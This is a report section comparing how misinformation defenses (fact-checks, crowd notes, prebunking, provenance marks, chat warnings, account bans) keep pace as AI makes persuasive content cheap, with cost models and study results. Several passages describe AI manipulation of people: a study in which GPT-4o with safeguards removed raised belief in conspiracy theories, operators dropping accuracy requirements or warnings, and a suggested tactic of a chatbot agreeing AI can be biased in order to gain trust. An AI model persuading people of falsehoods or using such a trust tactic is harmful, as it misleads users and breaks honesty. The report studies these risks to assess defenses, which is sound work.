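Unlike a fact-checker's verdict, which is the same for everyone, a conversation can address one person's reasons for a belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had a chatbot answer those reasons. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that this durably reduced belief by 22%. They also summarise a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot was told to persuade without presenting counterevidence, so the effect seems to have come mostly from the facts.

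Rani and colleagues asked whether such conversations also teach people to spot falsehoods on their own. Over a month, 67 people judged news items, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The study was small, and harder items or boredom could explain part of the decline. The 21% gain may also be too high, because before the study began the researchers removed six items that the chatbot had judged incorrectly.

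The same ability can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when it argued for a theory as much as it lowered belief when it argued against one. Requiring the chatbot to use only accurate claims weakens its case for a conspiracy theory, but a propagandist who controls the chatbot can leave out that requirement.

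Like tiplines, this kind of correction reaches only people who seek it out, but the participants in these experiments talked to the chatbot because researchers asked them to.

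## Which defenses keep pace as persuasive content becomes free?

A defense keeps pace if it keeps removing the same share of influence as persuasive content multiplies, without its cost growing as fast as the content. That depends on which work people have to repeat. Fact-checkers start again with each new claim and teachers with each new class, while a company that signs image files sets up its software once. In the models below, any input without a named source is illustrative.

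### Fact-checks and new claims

For professional fact-checks, the model is a simple division:

**share of claims checked = checks per day / new claims per day**

If fact-checkers can handle 100 claims a day, they cover 10% when 1,000 new ones appear daily and 1% when 10,000 do. Getting back to 10% would take ten times the staff.

R Street estimates that AI-written Community Notes on X may have saved $577,000 to $3.4 million in professional fact-checking labor. That is about $100 to $600 for each of the roughly 5,700 published AI notes in its data. At that rate, checking all 10,000 claims a day would cost $1 million to $6 million daily. A chatbot that makes 37 checkable claims per conversation and costs $0.05 per conversation to run could produce 10,000 claims for about $14, although many would repeat one another.

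Repetition helps fact-checkers, because checking a copy of an old claim takes far less work than checking a new one. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) collected 23 million Twitter posts about 430 misleading stories from the 2020 US election. That is about 53,000 posts per story, but only about four new stories a day. A small team could look into four stories a day, and software could attach the team's verdicts to the copies. A tenfold rise in posts is therefore a much smaller problem if the posts repeat old claims than if they make new ones.

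AI could weaken this advantage by rewording a claim until matching software no longer recognises it, or by making the claim only in private chats.

The 1% figure is a worst case, because fact-checkers don't pick claims at random. If the 100 most popular claims get 60% of all views, checking those 100 covers 60% of what people see. Speed is then the bigger problem, since only about 11% of posts in the study of the 2022 midterms appeared after a check.

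### Crowd notes and volunteers' time

AI can draft corrections cheaply, though not for free. The number of notes in Li and Bakker's trial depended on their budget for AI models. Their program skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because it judged them unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. X published 13.1% of the notes the program wrote, so the program researched at least 12 posts for each published note. If each post cost $0.50 to research, a published note would cost at least $6. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, a public log of another AI note writer, includes a request for donations because "tokens are expensive" (tokens are the units of text AI companies charge for).

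Approval takes far more resources than drafting. By R Street's estimate, volunteers spend 7.6 hours rating for each published AI note, which would cost $114 at $15 an hour, about the same as a cheap professional check. Volunteers work for nothing, so the limit is how many hours they will give:

**notes published = ratings available / ratings needed per published note**

If X's users submitted 300,000 ratings a day and each published Community Note took 300 ratings, X could publish 1,000 notes a day, whether users shared 10,000 misleading posts or 100,000.

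Better drafting raises this number, but only up to a point. Miller and colleagues found that 29% of ratings on notes by SpaceXAI's Community Writer went to notes that X published, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. Even if every note succeeded, the same number of ratings would yield only about 3.4 times as many published notes. To publish more than that, X would have to require fewer ratings per note or let AI programs rate notes, and the second option would end human control over what appears.

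AI writers also depend on users to flag posts. Even the longest list that X gives them covers posts that account for 8.1% of views on X, and the median post on it is about three hours old. A chatbot's direct replies need no ratings, so it can keep up with any number of questions, but users have to ask them.

### Training and the number of people

For prebunking and lessons, the amount of persuasive content doesn't enter the formula at all:

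**yearly cost = people × sessions per year × cost per session**

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an unskippable YouTube advertisement at $0.05 per person, and a short prebunking video would probably cost about the same. Showing one to 50 million adults every month would cost $30 million a year. If the effect lasted five months, as the Instagram study suggests, showing it every five months would cost $6 million a year, so making lessons last matters more than making them cheaper. In the YouTube trial, the share of people who could name the technique rose by roughly 4.5 percentage points, which at $0.05 a view is about $1.10 for each additional person. The cost of each additional person who resists a real attempt is unknown and probably much higher.

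Defenders and persuaders compete for the same advertising space, but a persuader can choose a few targets, while defenders have to reach everyone who might be targeted. Advertisements can also miss their intended audience. In the trial on X by Roozenbeek and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw one. At that rate, defenders would have to target about 13 million people to reach one million.

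A school course costs more per person. Four 90-minute classes, as in Bihar, take six hours to teach. At $30 an hour and 25 pupils to a class, that is $7.20 a pupil, or about $14 if preparation takes as long as teaching. At the higher figure, a country with 700,000 pupils in each year group would spend about $10 million a year. Time is a greater obstacle than money, because if each year group makes up 1.2% of the population, teaching one year group every year for ten years would reach only 12% of the country.

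The effect of training also depends on who takes it. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of such methods, points out that people can ignore training, which makes it ethically unobjectionable but lets those who most need it opt out. Suppose half the population takes a lesson that cuts their belief in misleading posts by 10%. If they see half of all misleading posts, total belief falls by 5%. If the heaviest readers of such posts skip the lesson and the trained half sees only a fifth of the posts, total belief falls by 2%.

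### Provenance and the weakest link

A provenance mark has to get through two stages before anyone can see it:

**share of files that arrive marked = share that AI tools mark × share whose marks platforms show**

If tools mark 90% of files and platforms show 30% of the marks, viewers see marks on 27% of files. Because software adds the marks, this share stays the same however many files people make. Marking every file would raise it only to 30%, while doubling the share of marks that platforms show to 60% would raise it to 54%. Regulators therefore have more to gain from getting platforms to show more marks.

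Propaganda will do worse than 27%. If propagandists use tools that add marks only 10% of the time, 3% of their files arrive marked.

A news agency can go on signing all of its own photographs as AI images multiply, because the number it takes does not rise. Readers who know that the agency always signs can then ask for the signed record of any picture shared in its name.

### Warnings and the number of conversations

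For a warning shown in a chat window, the model is:

**cut in total influence = share of conversations with a warning × cut in each one**

Orchinik and Rand found that warnings cut persuasion by 48%. If warnings appeared in half of conversations, they would cut total influence by 24%, however many conversations people had. The warnings are a few sentences long and cost almost nothing to display. Orchinik and Rand state that they have run no other studies of such warnings on political persuasion, so the 48% was not picked as the best of several results.

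The 24% cut assumes that conversations with warnings are as manipulative as those without. If honest companies show the warning and propagandists don't, it might appear in half of all conversations but only a tenth of the persuasive ones, and the cut would be about 5%. The estimate also assumes that people keep reading the warnings. If repetition halved the effect of each warning, the cut would be 12%.

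### Ten times as much content

| Defense | Illustrative starting point | Result at the start | Result with ten times as much content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checks | 100 checks a day, 1,000 new claims | 10% of claims checked | 1% |
| Crowd notes | 1,000 notes a day, 10,000 misleading posts | 10% of posts corrected | 1% |
| Prebunking and lessons | Half of people trained, 10% less belief | 5% less influence | 5% |
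| Provenance | 90% of files marked, 30% of marks shown | 27% of files arrive marked | 27% |
| AI warnings | Half of conversations, 48% less persuasion | 24% less influence | 24% |

The percentages measure different things, so the useful comparison is along each row.

A defense that cuts persuasion by a steady percentage can still leave people worse off. If persuasive conversations became ten times as common and each worked as well as before, a 24% cut would leave 7.6 times the original influence. The influence of posts is less likely to grow in proportion to their number, because posts compete for the same limited attention.

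### Do several defenses work better than one?

Most trials test a single defense with their own headlines and questions, which makes the results hard to compare. *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions in the same setting, with 33,233 Americans and a mix of true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. Many different interventions improved people's judgement of what was accurate and what to share. If many methods work, cost and reach become better reasons to choose one over another. These results may not carry over to a chatbot that replies to the user, because the test used headlines.

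*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* reports another trial, which showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland misinformation about climate change or COVID-19. Some first read a warning about common misleading strategies, and others read a correction afterwards. Both helped, and corrections helped slightly more. But one warning can cover many false messages, while somebody has to write a correction for each one, so corrections would lose their small advantage once writers could no longer keep up.

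Naming the European Commission as the source of a correction made no significant difference overall. But among people with little trust in the European Union, corrections that named the Commission did less to reduce the credibility of the misinformation. Governments that want to reach sceptical citizens may do better to let others deliver the correction.

Spearing and colleagues describe the continued influence effect, in which people still partly rely on a false claim after a clear and credible correction. This is a reason to combine corrections with defenses that act earlier.

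#### A simulation of combined measures

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated what several measures would do together on a whole platform. They adapted a model of infectious disease in which a few people infect many others. For each five-minute interval, it predicts the number of new posts about a story from its virality, a score for how widely the story is visible at that moment:

**virality now = virality five minutes ago × decay + log(followers of everyone who just posted)**

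In the model, an account with a million followers adds more to a story's spread than one with a hundred, and a story fades as users tire of it. The researchers fitted the model to 454 bursts of sharing from the 2020 election, then changed the rules and ran it again.

| Measure | Fall in posts about misleading stories |
|---|---|
| Remove every post on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove every post on the story after four hours | 55.6% |
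| Cut the virality of every story by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Persuade people to share 10% less misinformation | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts that spread three misleading stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| More aggressive combination | 63.0% |

The top three rows assume that a platform catches every story, which no platform can do. The modest combination slows 5% of stories after two hours and removes a fifth of those, or about 1% of all stories, after four hours. It also assumes 10% less sharing, keeps existing bans, and bans large or verified accounts after three misleading stories.

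Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measures that don't require judging each new claim before it spreads. A small change in sharing has a large effect because each person who doesn't share a story also keeps it from their followers, some of whom would have passed it on. Stronger measures bring diminishing returns, since the aggressive version roughly doubles most of the settings but adds less than ten percentage points to the benefit.

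No one has tested the simulation in the real world, which would require a platform to apply the measures to millions of users. It reproduces the volume of posts in 2020 well, but the researchers fitted it to the same events. One result also looks wrong, since the paper reports that existing bans cut posts by 30% but gives an interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The model covers only one platform and leaves out stories with heavy news coverage. The assumed 10% fall in sharing is optimistic for prebunking, since the trial of video advertisements on X found no meaningful change in what people posted.

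#### Do the side effects add up too?

Several defenses together may also make people doubt true news. Hoes and colleagues compared three common approaches, fact-checks, media literacy tips and news stories about misinformation, with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They also tested a redesigned version of each.

In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims about two and a half times as much as standard media literacy tips did. They were also the only approach that made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones, and no approach did so in Poland. News coverage of misinformation had the most worrying effects. It made people in both countries more sceptical of true claims, and in Poland the ordinary version, which didn't mention how rare misinformation is, made people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

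The redesigned fact-checks did not reliably prevent a rise in scepticism. Those that focused on the claim instead of the politician who made it caused no detectable rise in the United States, but they did in Poland, where ordinary fact-checks did better on this measure.

A follow-up survey in the United States found that the good and bad effects had all disappeared after a week, but a campaign that repeats its message every month would renew them each time. Each participant saw only one approach, so we can't tell from this experiment whether scepticism builds up when people see fact-checks, tips and warnings in the same week. People already lean towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Anyone who runs several defenses at once should therefore also measure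 belief in true news.

### Persuaders who fight back

In the models, persuaders don't respond to defenses, but real persuaders can, sometimes for free. An operator can switch to a new claim when fact-checkers address the old one. If prebunking has taught people to recognize fear and scapegoating, a chatbot can use calm lists of facts instead. An operator can avoid provenance marks by using an open-weight tool that doesn't add them. A chatbot might even use a warning to gain trust, by agreeing that AI can be biased and then offering sources that seem to settle the matter. This tactic is worth testing in a trial.

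Defenses hold up best when getting around them takes something AI hasn't made easy to get. An operator whose popular account is banned has to build a new audience, and one who wants to vote down a Community Note needs accounts with a believable rating history. AI can do much of that work, but it can't make followers arrive faster or shorten the months it takes to build a history. Even so, platforms can overdo account bans. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation, a three-strikes rule based on follower counts had a large effect only when it covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which would mean banning tens of thousands of people.

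A persuader who uses only true facts can escape fact-checks, provenance records and much of prebunking. Lateral reading may still help, since other sources can supply what the persuader left out. A warning like Orchinik and Rand's may also help, because its point about one-sided information applies even when every sentence is accurate.

Persuasion is hardest to defend against when the persuader owns the channel. A company or government that runs a chatbot can leave out the warning, and one that runs a social network can drop provenance marks, end payments to fact-checkers or change the formula for publishing notes. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The layoffs show how quickly an owner can remove a defense, though they were not themselves propaganda.

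The consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* compares measures that change systems with those that help individuals. System-level measures may be more effective, while individual ones raise fewer concerns about free expression and rely less on technology companies. A pupil who has learned lateral reading keeps the skill no matter who owns the platform. But when the government is the persuader, it usually also runs the schools, so independent media and foreign fact-checkers may be the only defenses left.

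### How the defenses compare

The defenses at the top of this table lose least when content multiplies.

| Defense | What it acts on | What limits it | Best evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI warnings | Conversations | Whether operators show them and users keep reading | Orchinik and Rand: 48% less persuasion, measured straight after the chat | A dishonest operator leaves the warning out |
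| Long media literacy courses | People | Teachers, and the years needed to reach adults | Bihar trial: discernment up 0.26 standard deviations after four months | Pupils may not use the skill outside class |
| Prebunking | People, repeatedly | Advertising money and fading memory | YouTube trial: about 4.5 points more correct answers within a day | Persuaders switch to techniques the lesson didn't cover |
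| Provenance | Files | The platforms that drop or hide marks | Indicator's first audit: platforms labelled 33% of AI posts | Plain text and unmarked tools |
| Account bans and limits on spread | Accounts and viral stories | Platforms' willingness, and the cost to free expression | Bak-Coleman and colleagues: 53% fewer posts, in a simulation that also assumed less sharing | The platform's owner may be the persuader |
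| Crowd notes, including AI drafts | Posts | Volunteers' ratings | Slaughter and colleagues: 46% fewer reposts after a note | Most sharing happens before the note appears |
| Professional fact-checks | New claims | Staff time | Trial of 22 fact-checks in four countries: false belief down at least 0.59 points out of five | The median check came four days after the story |
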